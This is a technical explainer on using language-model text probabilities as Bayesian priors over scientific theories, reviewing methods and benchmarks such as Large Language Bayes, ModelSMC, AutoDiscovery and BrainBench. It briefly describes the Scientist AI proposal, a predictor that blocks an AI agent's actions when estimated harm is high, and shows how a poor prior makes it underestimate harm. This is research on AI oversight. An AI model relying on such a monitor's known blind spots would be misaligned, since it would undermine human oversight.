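# Using language model probabilities as priors over scientific theories

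## What a prior over theories is and what a language model's probability measures

A prior is the probability that a person or a program gives to a theory before taking the data under study into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of those data if the theory is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data. A language model, a program that predicts text, can supply a prior for any scientific theory that can be put into words, because it assigns a probability to every string of words. That probability may not be a good prior, because the model learned it from what people write, and people write things for many reasons other than their being true.

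### Bayes' rule in odds and in bits

With two theories on the table, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. The formula follows from the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, where each theory's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is the same for both theories, so it cancels, and there is no need to calculate the probability of the data under every conceivable theory.

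One theory of stomach ulcers blamed excess acid and another blamed a bacterium. The bacterial theory prevailed. To use invented numbers, suppose the prior odds were 1000 to 1 in favor of acid, and each experiment in a series gave a result ten times as probable if the bacterium causes ulcers as if acid does.

| Experiments so far | Odds, acid to bacterium | Bits in favour of acid | Probability of the bacterium |
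|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 to 1 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 6.64 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 3.32 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | −3.32 | 90.9% |

After three experiments, the odds are even. The calculation in the table depends on there being only two candidate theories and on the outcome of one experiment not changing the chances of the next, given either theory.

The third column gives the base-2 logarithm of the odds, in bits. One bit is a factor of two, and multiplying odds corresponds to adding bits, so an experiment that favors the bacterium theory by a factor of ten reduces the acid theory's lead by 3.32 bits. The lead therefore measures how much evidence is needed to overcome a bad prior. If the odds had started at a million to one against the bacterium theory, it would have taken six such experiments to reach even odds. No amount of evidence can overcome a prior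 of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Predictions depend on the prior too. Suppose the acid theory gives a patient a 10% chance of healing on antibiotics and the bacterial theory gives 90% (these numbers are also invented). Averaging the two by their weights gives 10.1% at the start and 50% after three experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a predictor that averages over weighted theories in this way and could block an AI agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. If a true theory starts with far too little weight, the predictor will initially underestimate the probability of the harm that theory predicts. The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), says that even the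 posterior "can be mistaken" when the prior is bad.

### Why anyone would ask a language model

A standard method for setting priors over theories written in a formal language is to give shorter descriptions higher priors. In the version that Bengio and colleagues (2025) use, the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory, so each extra bit halves it. They leave the choice of language open. The method gives little help with theories in plain English. "Excess acid causes ulcers" and "a bacterium causes ulcers" are about equally long, and their length doesn't indicate whether bacteria can live in a stomach.

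Researchers who wanted Bayesian reasoning over English sentences have therefore had to choose a prior. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fits its prior to human judgments, which proved important both for matching those judgments and for doing the task well. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses a hand-made prior that favours shorter or simpler hypotheses. Its language model serves only as a proposal distribution, from which the system draws candidate theories before weighing them. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses the language model's own distribution over text as the prior, but only draws samples from it because scoring any single hypothesis is intractable.

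The other motive is to save labour. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) starts from the premise that many experts have neither the time nor the training to write formal Bayesian models. Its method has a language model write many candidate models from a plain description and then averages their results. Huang (2025), in *LLM-BI*, counts specifying priors among the main barriers to wider use of Bayesian inference, and got a language model to produce usable priors from ordinary prose. That was a proof of concept on linear regression, which is very different from assigning priors to theories of disease. The approach is still attractive because a large model's training text includes much of the literature that an expert would consult, across more fields than any one expert has read.

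### How a language model scores a sentence

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The fragments need not match anything a linguist would recognise: as Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), the model GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", where a standard linguistic corpus has "do" and "n't". At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The string probability, the probability of an exact sequence, is the product of these, with one more factor for stopping:

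P(string) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(end | all the tokens)

Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that product, measured in bits. A text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and it is higher for less probable text.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a toy example in which the only token is the letter "a" and a string of n letters has probability 2 to the power −(n+1). At each step, the model has a one-half chance of stopping. Three letters therefore have a surprisal of 4 bits, and ten letters have 11. The longer string is less probable because there are more steps at which the text could have gone another way. It is no less credible, since neither string makes a claim.

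Now score the ulcer theories. Imagine a model whose training text predates the success of the bacterial theory, let each word be one token, and invent the surprisals:

| Step | "Acid causes ulcers" | "Bacteria cause ulcers" |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Verb | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| "ulcers" | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| End of string | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total | 20 bits | 30 bits |

The gap is 10 bits, or 1024 to 1. A builder who used this ratio as prior odds would start the ulcer example almost exactly where it started above, with the bacterial theory needing three experiments to reach even odds. But the gap could reflect either how stomachs work or how medical prose is written.

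Training determines what a language model's probabilities are meant to measure. In the first and longest stage, a program adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of the tokens that come next in the training text. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) class this as distribution estimation, where a perfect result would reproduce the distribution that generated the text. Suppose nine in ten texts continue "ulcers come from" with "acid" and one in ten with "bacteria". A model that puts 90% on "acid" has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits there. The average rises to 0.68 bits if the model puts 99% on "acid", and to 5.98 bits if it puts 99% on "bacteria", the correct answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards 90% on "acid", whichever theory is right.

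A high string probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, as Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood*. Rare things happen daily, such as someone winning the lottery or being diagnosed with a rare disease, and a lie that appears a million times in the training text becomes probable while staying false. Like much of the machine learning literature, Lopez-Paz uses "likelihood" to mean the probability of text. This differs from the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and confusing the two can easily lead to a broken system. Wagner and Abend point out that the frequencies in text would match the frequencies of events only if the text consisted of faithful reports, in proportion to how often things happen. Real text doesn't. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

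Predicting text well can still require some tracking of truth, because false statements cluster. In the annotated news articles behind *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), about 2.1% of event mentions were certainly false. If these were distributed at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 4 times in 10,000, but the observed rate was 9 in 10,000. A model that detects signs that a document is unreliable can therefore predict the rest of it better. This incentive to track truth looks modest, and although it helps separate good documents from bad ones, it doesn't help with the errors a prior most needs to avoid, which are those that good documents share, as medical textbooks once shared the acid theory.

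### Written, believed, true

Three probabilities are easy to confuse: that someone writes a sentence, that someone would call it true if asked, and that it is true.

The probability that a given stretch of text is exactly "The Earth is flat" is tiny, perhaps one in many millions, and the people who write it include debunkers, comedians and historians as well as believers. The probability that an American adult would call the sentence true is about 10%, according to the 2022 survey from which Wagner and Abend take their figures; 80% said the Earth is round and 10% were unsure. The probability that the sentence is true is practically zero. If we used the survey figures as priors in the ulcer arithmetic, the odds against a flat Earth would be only 8 to 1, or 3 bits, and a single experiment favoring it by a factor of ten, perhaps a fluke, would make a flat Earth more probable than a round one.

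*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a string's probability as a sum over the messages a writer might have in mind. Each message contributes its own probability multiplied by the probability that the writer would express it in those words, with or without a grammatical error. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people write about some man more often than about a Cordelia, regardless of who actually went. Message probability can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge" because Earth has only one moon. This is a problem for a prior over theories because message probability measures how often people express an idea, and a true idea can be one that people hardly ever express.

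A language model can give false statements higher probability than true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between the truth of simple statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, gave them. The correlation was +0.85 for sentences placing a city in a country and +0.95 for sentences translating Spanish words, but with "not" inserted, it fell to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France. The model's probabilities followed the association between Paris and France, which matches the truth in plain affirmative sentences. The model is old, but the result follows from the way people write, because they mention France near Paris whether or not the sentence is negated.

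The signal is weaker on a broader set of statements. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how often a randomly picked true statement outscored a randomly picked false one, where 0.5 is guessing. String probability reached 0.725 in English and 0.560 in Thai. Asking the model whether the claim was true, which gives what this report calls an elicited belief, did worse in English at 0.618, but dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised this to 0.744. Their own method reached 0.778. It compares the probability of a claim's text after a description of a factual statement with its probability after a description of a non-factual one, so anything that affects both, such as an unusual word, tends to cancel. These results suggest that string probability carries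 some information about truth, mixed with much that is unrelated to it.

When a model is asked a question, the probability that it gives a particular answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct, even if the model has the facts right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone rewarded for correct guesses should say "heads" on every toss, so the probability of the answer "heads" is 100% while the probability of heads is 60%. Wagner and Abend use this example and conclude that a model should report its probabilities in words or numbers, since the probability of its giving an answer is a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues (2025) want the Scientist AI to separate the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it. Multiplying the probability that each step of an argument is true, given the earlier steps, yields the probability that all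 the steps are true, whereas multiplying the probabilities of the words yields only the probability of that wording.

Language models also don't necessarily give neutral answers when the prompt contains no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the log-odds of a model's answers as the sum of a standing preference, the evidence in the prompt and noise. To isolate the preference, they asked three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families which of 26 alphabet shifts had encoded a string of random letters. The string gave no reason to choose one shift over another, but each model clearly favoured some shifts, and the favourites differed between models.

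*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes more finely between the probability of the next token, the probability of a whole phrase, a probability that the model prints as a number, and a posterior. A posterior is defined only relative to a declared prior, likelihood and account of the evidence. A language model yields the other three directly, but turning any of them into a useful prior takes several steps in the right order.

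Someone building a prior from a language model first decides what the probability will be used for. They then get a number for each theory from the model, remove the effects of wording and length, and choose between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Next they test the prior for distortion from claims that are merely repeated often, subjects with little written about them, the loss of rare ideas when models train on other models' output, and cultural, linguistic and political slant. They also test it on scientific revolutions whose outcome is known. When they update the prior on data, they have to avoid counting the same evidence in both the prior and the likelihood. Finally, they repair the problems and, where repairs fall short, use a prior that isn't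 based on text frequency.

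## Deciding what the model's probability will be used for

A system that weighs theories can use a language model in three ways. It can sample candidate theories from the model and get their priors from somewhere else. It can use how often the model generates a theory as that theory's prior. Or it can prompt the model with the question of whether a theory is true and treat the answer as an elicited belief. The choice determines where the model's biases enter and whether data can remove them later.

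Drawing and weighting are easy to confuse because both begin by asking the model for theories repeatedly. Suppose a builder asks 1,000 times what causes stomach ulcers, and the model answers "acid" 900 times, "stress" 99 times and "a bacterium" once (these numbers are invented, like the earlier ones). If the builder uses the model only to propose theories, they discard the repeats, keep the three theories and set the priors by another rule, such as one third each. If they also use the model to weight the theories, the repeats count, and the prior odds are 900 to 1 for acid over the bacterium. Three experiments that each favor the bacterium by a factor of ten would be just enough to overcome those odds.

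### Drawing candidate theories

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to propose equations that might describe an unknown system, such as two accounts of how a drug slows an enzyme. A separate program fits each equation's unknown constants and calculates its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the values the constants might take. All the equations have equal priors, so their posteriors are proportional to their marginal likelihoods. The program then picks the experiment expected to be most informative, adds the result to the data, and gives the language model feedback on how well each equation is doing and where it fits badly. The language model proposes new equations, and the cycle repeats. On four simulated benchmarks, this system had a lower final prediction error than the other agents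 tested.

Once an equation is in the pool, it makes no difference how often the language model would have written it. The model's bias affects only which equations enter the pool, unless the model also chooses the priors for the constants, on which the marginal likelihood depends. Yuh and colleagues set those priors by fixed rules. In Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the language model writes them into each candidate program, so its bias can also affect the marginal likelihood. Yuh and colleagues also hid the variables' names and the task descriptions on three of their four benchmarks, which kept the model from using much of the opinion and knowledge in the literature.

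Showing a model data before it proposes theories may not change its proposals much. Liu, Yu and He (2025), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, compared hypotheses that models wrote after seeing labelled examples with hypotheses they wrote without any. Across three strategies, five real-world tasks and three models, removing the examples barely lowered the quality of the hypotheses or their usefulness in later tasks. The models' prior was also hard to override when the researchers flipped the labels. Data did help with choosing among hypotheses, since the best results came from a strategy that refined them over several rounds. A builder can therefore expect most candidates to reflect the model's prior, and use the data to weigh them. This works less well when the data contradict accepted opinion, because the model may never propose the right theory.

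*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, tests the simplest form of proposing. A model suggested numerical solutions to an optimisation problem, received a score for each and tried again. It beat random guessing but did much worse than the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard statistical method that concentrates its guesses where earlier ones scored well. Combining the two gave the best average result, though both the model and the combination varied widely over five repeats. The problem, finding the best point on a shifted ellipsoid, has no scientific content, so a model's knowledge of the literature couldn't help. The result is a reason to pair a proposer with a proper search method, but it is little evidence of how well models propose theories of disease.

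### Using frequency as the prior

In *Large Language Bayes*, Justin Domke makes the model's habits part of the inference. The method has three steps:

1. A user describes a problem in plain language, and a language model writes a statistical model for it as a computer program. In most of the tests, Llama-3.3-70B did this 1,024 times per problem.
2. The system throws out programs that don't run. For each of the others, it calculates a posterior for the quantity the user asked about and estimates the marginal likelihood.
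3. It averages the posteriors, giving each program a weight proportional to its marginal likelihood.

The probability p(m) that the language model assigns to a program m acts as the prior, even though it doesn't appear in these steps. Bayes' rule requires a weight of p(m) × p(x | m), where x is the data and p(x | m) is the marginal likelihood. But the model already generates programs at the rate p(m), so the system has to divide by p(m) to avoid applying it twice, which leaves a weight of p(x | m). A program that the model writes 300 times is counted 300 times in the average. The system therefore doesn't need to know p(m), which is often unavailable because some companies don't disclose it and a model that reasons in writing first can reach the same program by many routes.

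In one of Domke's tests, the user has a coin straight from the US mint and reports 14 heads in 20 flips. The two highest-scoring programs received about 3.6% of the weight each. Several hundred others, which assumed a coin even closer to fair, received about 0.32% each and together outweighed the top two. The answer was therefore determined by the kind of program the model tended to write, which was reasonable for a coin from the mint.

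The individual weights look wrong, though. A top program weighs eleven times as much as a popular one, which is more than 20 flips can justify. Even the best-fitting coin, with a 70% chance of heads, makes 14 heads in 20 only 5.2 times as probable as a fair coin does. For the two example programs printed in the 2025 preprint, the true ratio is about 1.04. A plausible explanation is that the estimates left out the constants that make each prior add up to one, since those constants differ by a factor of ten. Correct weights would have given the popular programs a bigger majority.

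In principle, enough data can overcome a popular program's lead if a rival appears at all, as another test illustrates. Given 22 days of weather, 8 of them rainy, many programs treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain tomorrow near 36%. Others treated tomorrow as likely to resemble today and put it near 67%. The unweighted average was 57%, but the weighted average was 79%, because one program that tracked patterns over several days received nearly all the weight. The 79% figure may suffer from the same error as the coin test, since that program has very broad priors and would gain most from missing constants, but the principle still holds.

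Discarding broken programs also changes the prior. In a problem about opinion polls, only 568 of the 1,024 programs ran, and the more sophisticated ones often failed. In a problem about gold in a rod, only 71 of 16,384 ran with the larger dataset. The effective prior is therefore how often the model writes a theory in working code, which puts complicated theories at a disadvantage however plausible they are.

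The way a program is written can also distort its weight. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) illustrates this with a textbook problem about eight schools, each with its own effect on test scores. A program can define each school's effect directly, or define it as a number of standard deviations from the average and then rescale. The two versions are mathematically the same theory, so their marginal likelihoods are identical. But Domke's method only estimates a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and the bound is tighter for one version than for the other. Under his procedure, the weights differed by a factor of 1.9 for the eight schools and 8.9 for a similar problem with 64 groups. With 100 times as many samples per estimate, the factors were still 1.3 and 3.2. In 360 programs from six language models, Xu found that some models always defined the effects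 directly and others never did. A model's coding habits therefore affect the part of the calculation that should depend on the data. Xu's remedy is to generate equivalent versions of each program, check that they match, and keep the tightest bound.

A theory can get a weight close to 100% without being close to certain. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Domke's weighting with stacking in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, a follow-up that Domke co-wrote. They see no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates. They generated 250 programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict US counties' losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes. Domke's weighting put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single program each time. Stacking chooses weights according to how well the mixture predicts observations left out of the fitting.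 For wildfires, it moved two thirds of the weight to a different program, but accuracy on new counties hardly changed, so the data had not really singled out one program. Stacking weights aren't posteriors, so they suit someone who wants good predictions better than someone who wants the probability of a theory. Bhide and colleagues also deleted duplicate programs before weighting the rest, which removes part of the frequency prior.

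### When the generating process sees the data

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to simulators, which are programs that imitate a system such as a neuron. Its algorithm, ModelSMC, improves a population of simulators over several rounds. At the end of each round, it gives each simulator a weight proportional to the estimated probability of the data under that simulator. If a few simulators hold most of the weight, it starts the next round by copying those and dropping weaker ones. The language model then rewrites some of the population after reading earlier versions and comments on how well they fit. The prior, which nobody writes down or calculates, is the distribution of simulators that the generating process would produce without seeing any data.

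In practice the data does affect the process, through the comments. To correct for this, the algorithm would have to multiply each simulator's weight by the probability of generating that simulator without the comments, divided by the probability of generating it with them. If the language model would write a simulator 10% of the time without comments and 50% of the time with them, the simulator's weight should be divided by five. Wahl and colleagues can't calculate either probability, so they leave the correction out and describe their weights as approximate. In this example the simulator ends up with five times the weight it should have, and collecting more data doesn't supply the missing factor.

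One test used a published model of how the kidneys regulate potassium. The researchers replaced its account of the hormone aldosterone with a constant and used ModelSMC to find a replacement mechanism, based on measurements at five times under each of four diets. Nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of mechanisms that closely resembled the original one. Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data were enough to rule out broad classes of alternatives. But the published model dates from 2022, so the language model may have read it in training. With so few measurements, a strong prior could have produced the same agreement.

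Keeping a population of simulators didn't improve the fit either. On the neuron task, ModelSMC scored 256.0, while a version that kept only one simulator at a time scored 243.3 (lower is better). The population does allow a comparison between rival mechanisms, but that comparison is only as reliable as the weights.

### Theories the model never generates

Every method so far divides 100% of the weight among the theories in its pool, so a theory outside the pool has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. In the ulcer example, suppose that each experiment's result is ten times as probable under the bacterium theory as under the acid theory, and half as probable under the stress theory as under the acid theory. The table compares the 1,000 answers described above with a set in which the bacterium never came up and "stress" came up 100 times.

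| Experiments so far | Bacterium, if generated once | Bacterium, if never generated | Acid, if the bacterium was never generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 0% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0% | 99.7% |

Even if the correct theory appears only once in 1,000, five experiments are enough to identify it. If it never appears, the same five experiments make the acid theory look almost certain, because it only has to fit better than the stress theory. The weights don't reveal this error. Detecting it requires checking whether the leading theory fits the data well in absolute terms, which is why Yuh and colleagues send the language model a report of each equation's misfits. They point out that neither updating nor further observations will add a missing equation, so something has to propose it.

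A theory can also be missing by chance. If a model generates a theory once in 1,000 tries on average, 1,024 tries have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. For a theory that it generates once in 10,000 tries, the chance is about 10%. Domke's error analysis implies that when the data point strongly to one theory, the number of draws needed grows in proportion to that theory's rarity, so he wants the model's prior to be broad. More draws don't help if the model never generates the theory. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC approaches the correct posterior as the population grows, but only if the language model can generate every theory with nonzero posterior probability. Otherwise, it approaches the posterior restricted to the theories the model can generate.

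### Asking the model what it believes

Drawing and weighting both require theories that a computer can run to calculate the probability of the data under each one. "A bacterium causes ulcers" doesn't give a probability for a biopsy result until someone turns it into a statistical model. An elicited belief avoids this work, since the model can give a probability for any claim stated in words, but it may be no more informative than a small amount of data. *OpenEstimate*, a 2026 benchmark, asked six leading models to express estimates of real-world quantities as priors, and these were about as informative as five samples of the actual data.

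*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's elicited beliefs to decide which hypotheses to explore. The system receives a dataset but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. Both before and after seeing the result, the model answers several times whether the hypothesis is true. The system looks for hypotheses on which the answers change. It searches a tree in which each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, favoring branches that have produced such changes but also trying less explored ones.

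To measure the change, AutoDiscovery turns the answers into Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives n answers each time, with a answers of "true" before the result and b after it, the distributions are:

before: Beta(1 + a, 1 + n − a), with mean (1 + a) / (n + 2)

after: Beta(1 + a + b, 1 + 2n − a − b), with mean (1 + a + b) / (2n + 2)

The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. It counts only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5.

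If the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before it is given the result and 9 times out of 10 after, the mean moves from 3/12, or 0.25, to 12/22, or 0.55, even though the model now answers "true" 90% of the time. The formula pools the old and new answers as if they were 20 equally good observations. But the old answers reflect the model's probability without the result, and the new ones already combine that probability with the result. Collecting more answers doesn't help. With 100 answers each time in the same proportions, the mean is still 0.55, while the divergence is about ten times as large, though the model has received no more evidence.

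The formula also misses large changes. It counts an upward change as a surprise only if a + b is at least n, so a change from 2 "true" answers in 10 to 7 doesn't count. A change from 0 to 10, the largest possible, gives a mean of exactly 0.5 and counts only because the threshold includes ties. In a search tool, this mainly causes some discoveries to be overlooked. Treating 0.55 as the posterior probability of the hypothesis would be a worse mistake.

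The system doesn't calculate how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true or false, so its update isn't an application of Bayes' rule. If we read the raw answers as probabilities, going from 20% to 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 36. A builder can check whether the experiment was decisive enough to justify that ratio. Without such a check, the model's bias affects both the prior and the interpretation of the evidence. If the model's probability for a popular but false hypothesis barely changes after contrary evidence, the system will record no surprise and search elsewhere.

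On 21 datasets, with up to 500 hypotheses allowed on each, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. That comparison measured surprise by the model's own beliefs, but experts who reviewed more than 500 hypotheses were also surprised by 67% of those the system had flagged as surprising.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) change both the measure and the starting belief in a successor to AutoDiscovery, described in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They compare the average of the model's answers before the result with the average after it, and count a surprise when the two differ by at least 0.3. In the example above, the difference is 0.7 instead of the diluted 0.55. They also observe that AutoDiscovery ignores its earlier discoveries when it judges a hypothesis, so a finding can count as new when previous results already imply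 it. The new version shows the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its starting belief.

The extra context removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, a net drop of about 37.5%. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) treat this net drop as the share of surprises that was spurious. But neuroscience experts judged earlier findings relevant to only 30% of the surprises they reviewed, and social science experts to only 25%, so the model may be discarding some genuine surprises.

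Rewarding the system for finding surprises under the updated beliefs did not change how many it found. The number rose, by 31% on average, only when the system also skipped hypotheses on which earlier results had already shifted the model's belief and favoured those least like the ones it had tested. A better starting belief thus improved the scoring of hypotheses, but the system found better hypotheses only when it also changed how it chose what to test.

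## Getting a probability for a theory out of a model

A theory's probability can come from scoring its text with the model or from asking the model questions about the theory. The table lists six methods and the model access each one needs.

| Method | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Sum of log P(token given the earlier tokens) | The probability of every token in a text the builder supplies |
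| Per-token mean | That sum divided by the number of tokens | The same |
| "True" against "false" | P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")) | The probabilities of both words as the next token |
| Stated percentage | The number the model writes | Text answers |
| Share of "true" answers | "True" answers / all answers | Many text answers |
| Iterated elicitation | Share of question chains that end on the theory | Many text answers, and a way to simulate data from each theory |

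### Scoring the text

The builder puts each theory after the same prompt, such as "The cause of stomach ulcers is", and runs the model over the whole text once. The prompt's own tokens don't count towards the score. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the surprisals of the theories in bits, the priors are:

prior of theory i = 2^(−Sᵢ) / (2^(−S₁) + 2^(−S₂) + …)

In the invented ulcer example, the acid theory had 20 bits and the bacterial theory 30, so their priors are 99.9% and 0.1%.

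Every extra token adds surprisal, so a theory that takes a paragraph to state will get a lower probability than one that takes a line. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens removes most of this penalty, but it also changes the odds between theories. Both ulcer theories have four tokens, counting the end of the string, so their means are 5 and 7.5 bits. Putting those into the formula gives priors of 85% and 15%. The gap has shrunk from 10 bits to 2.5, although the model's probabilities haven't changed. The mean is therefore useful for ranking theories, but it doesn't give odds. The same is true of perplexity, which is 2 raised to the mean surprisal.

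### BrainBench

BrainBench (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*) was an early test of text scoring on scientific results. It used 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists altered the results in each, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", but not the background or methods. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice of the original. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The models did much worse when they scored only the sentence containing the altered result, so they were using information from the rest of the abstract.

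The two versions of an abstract differ by a few words, so most of the factors that make one text less probable than another cancel out when their probabilities are compared. Statements of competing theories are seldom so similar, so their probabilities need to be corrected for wording.

If a model is right 81.4% of the time, the odds that its choice is correct are 4.4 to 1 on average, or 2.1 bits. Accuracy was higher when the gap in perplexity was larger, so a larger gap should mean higher odds. Luo and colleagues call this relationship calibration, but a gap in perplexity isn't a probability. Anyone using it as a prior would have to convert it into one by fitting a curve to questions with known answers.

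The models could have read the abstracts in training. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity under the model with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a passage compresses badly but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did. The check may still miss an article that a model read only once. For models with known training data, the results for articles inside and outside that data overlapped heavily.

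Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained small models from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, which could not have included any of the test abstracts. The largest model, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), still beat the experts. A model of the same size trained on the same publications with every character in reverse order also beat them, so picking the real result evidently doesn't require reading as a person does.

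Models and experts also tended to find different abstracts difficult, and Luo and colleagues report that combining their judgments works better than using either group's alone. A later study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, examined such combinations on 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered, because the models' lead over the experts was smaller on those abstracts.

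BrainBench is good evidence that string probabilities carry information about results that haven't yet been published. But most journal abstracts report work that builds on accepted ideas, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how a model would score a theory that overturns them.

### Picking out the published hypothesis

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested models on a task closer to the builder's, choosing among many hypotheses. The study used 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines from the ResearchBench dataset. Each paper came with a summary of earlier work, a research question and 16 hypotheses, made up of the paper's own and 15 alternatives. Seven open models, with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, scored each hypothesis separately, given the summary and question.

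One score was the per-token mean. The other used logits, which are the numbers a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities:

log P(token) = logit of the token − log(sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary)

The raw-logit score averages the first term over the hypothesis and drops the second. GPT-5's provider doesn't expose the numbers needed for either score, so for comparison the researchers prompted the model to pick the best hypotheses from the full list.

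| Method | Published hypothesis ranked first | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.25% | – |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | – |
| Per-token mean | 33.1% | 27.8–36.8% |
| Raw logit | 32.8% | 13.5–53.1% |

Pooling the two scores gives 33.0%, about twice GPT-5's rate and five times the rate for guessing.

The best result, 53.1%, came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the raw-logit score. Rajwal and colleagues picked it after seeing all 14 combinations of model and score, and they advise treating it as an upper bound. The sampling error is under 3 percentage points, so chance alone doesn't explain the lead. But it is hard to know which model to use with the raw-logit score, since Gemma 2 2B reached only 13.5% with it. All seven models ranked the published hypothesis first on the same 167 papers with the per-token mean, but on only 3 with raw logits.

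The raw-logit score also can't serve as a prior, because adding 5 to every logit at some position changes the score but not the probabilities.

The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence against prompting than it looks, because the researchers tried only one prompt. They asked GPT-5 to rank all 16 hypotheses but return only the five most "plausible and well-supported", but a team may well publish a hypothesis because it is surprising. In Earth science, the published hypothesis made GPT-5's top five for only 18.5% of papers, when guessing would give 31%, so GPT-5 apparently rated many of the alternatives as more plausible.

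Rajwal and colleagues also report that the published hypothesis beat a given alternative in only 37.4% of GPT-5's comparisons, which is worse than guessing. That figure counts every published hypothesis outside GPT-5's top five as ranked last. Placing those hypotheses in the middle of the remaining ranks instead gives about 57%.

The target in this test was the published hypothesis. It may be false, and some of the alternatives may be true. A model can do well by predicting how a paper will continue from its introduction, which is very close to what it learned in training. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the published hypotheses may also be more fluent than the alternatives because experts wrote them. Fluent text tends to get a higher string probability.

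The success of the 1-billion-parameter model adds to this doubt. If the scores mainly reflected scientific knowledge, larger models should have done better, but with the per-token mean, the smallest model scored 32.2% and the largest 27.8%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the models also differ in training data and tuning. Still, a cue that a very small model can use is more likely to be in the wording than in the science.

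Some models may also have memorised the papers, which date from 2024 or later, since four of the seven models have training cut-offs between April 2024 and January 2025. But Rajwal and colleagues point out that the best results came from the two Llama models, whose training data end in December 2023. The three models with 2023 cut-offs took the top three places with raw logits, but the per-token mean showed no clear pattern. Preprints of some papers may also have appeared before the cut-offs.

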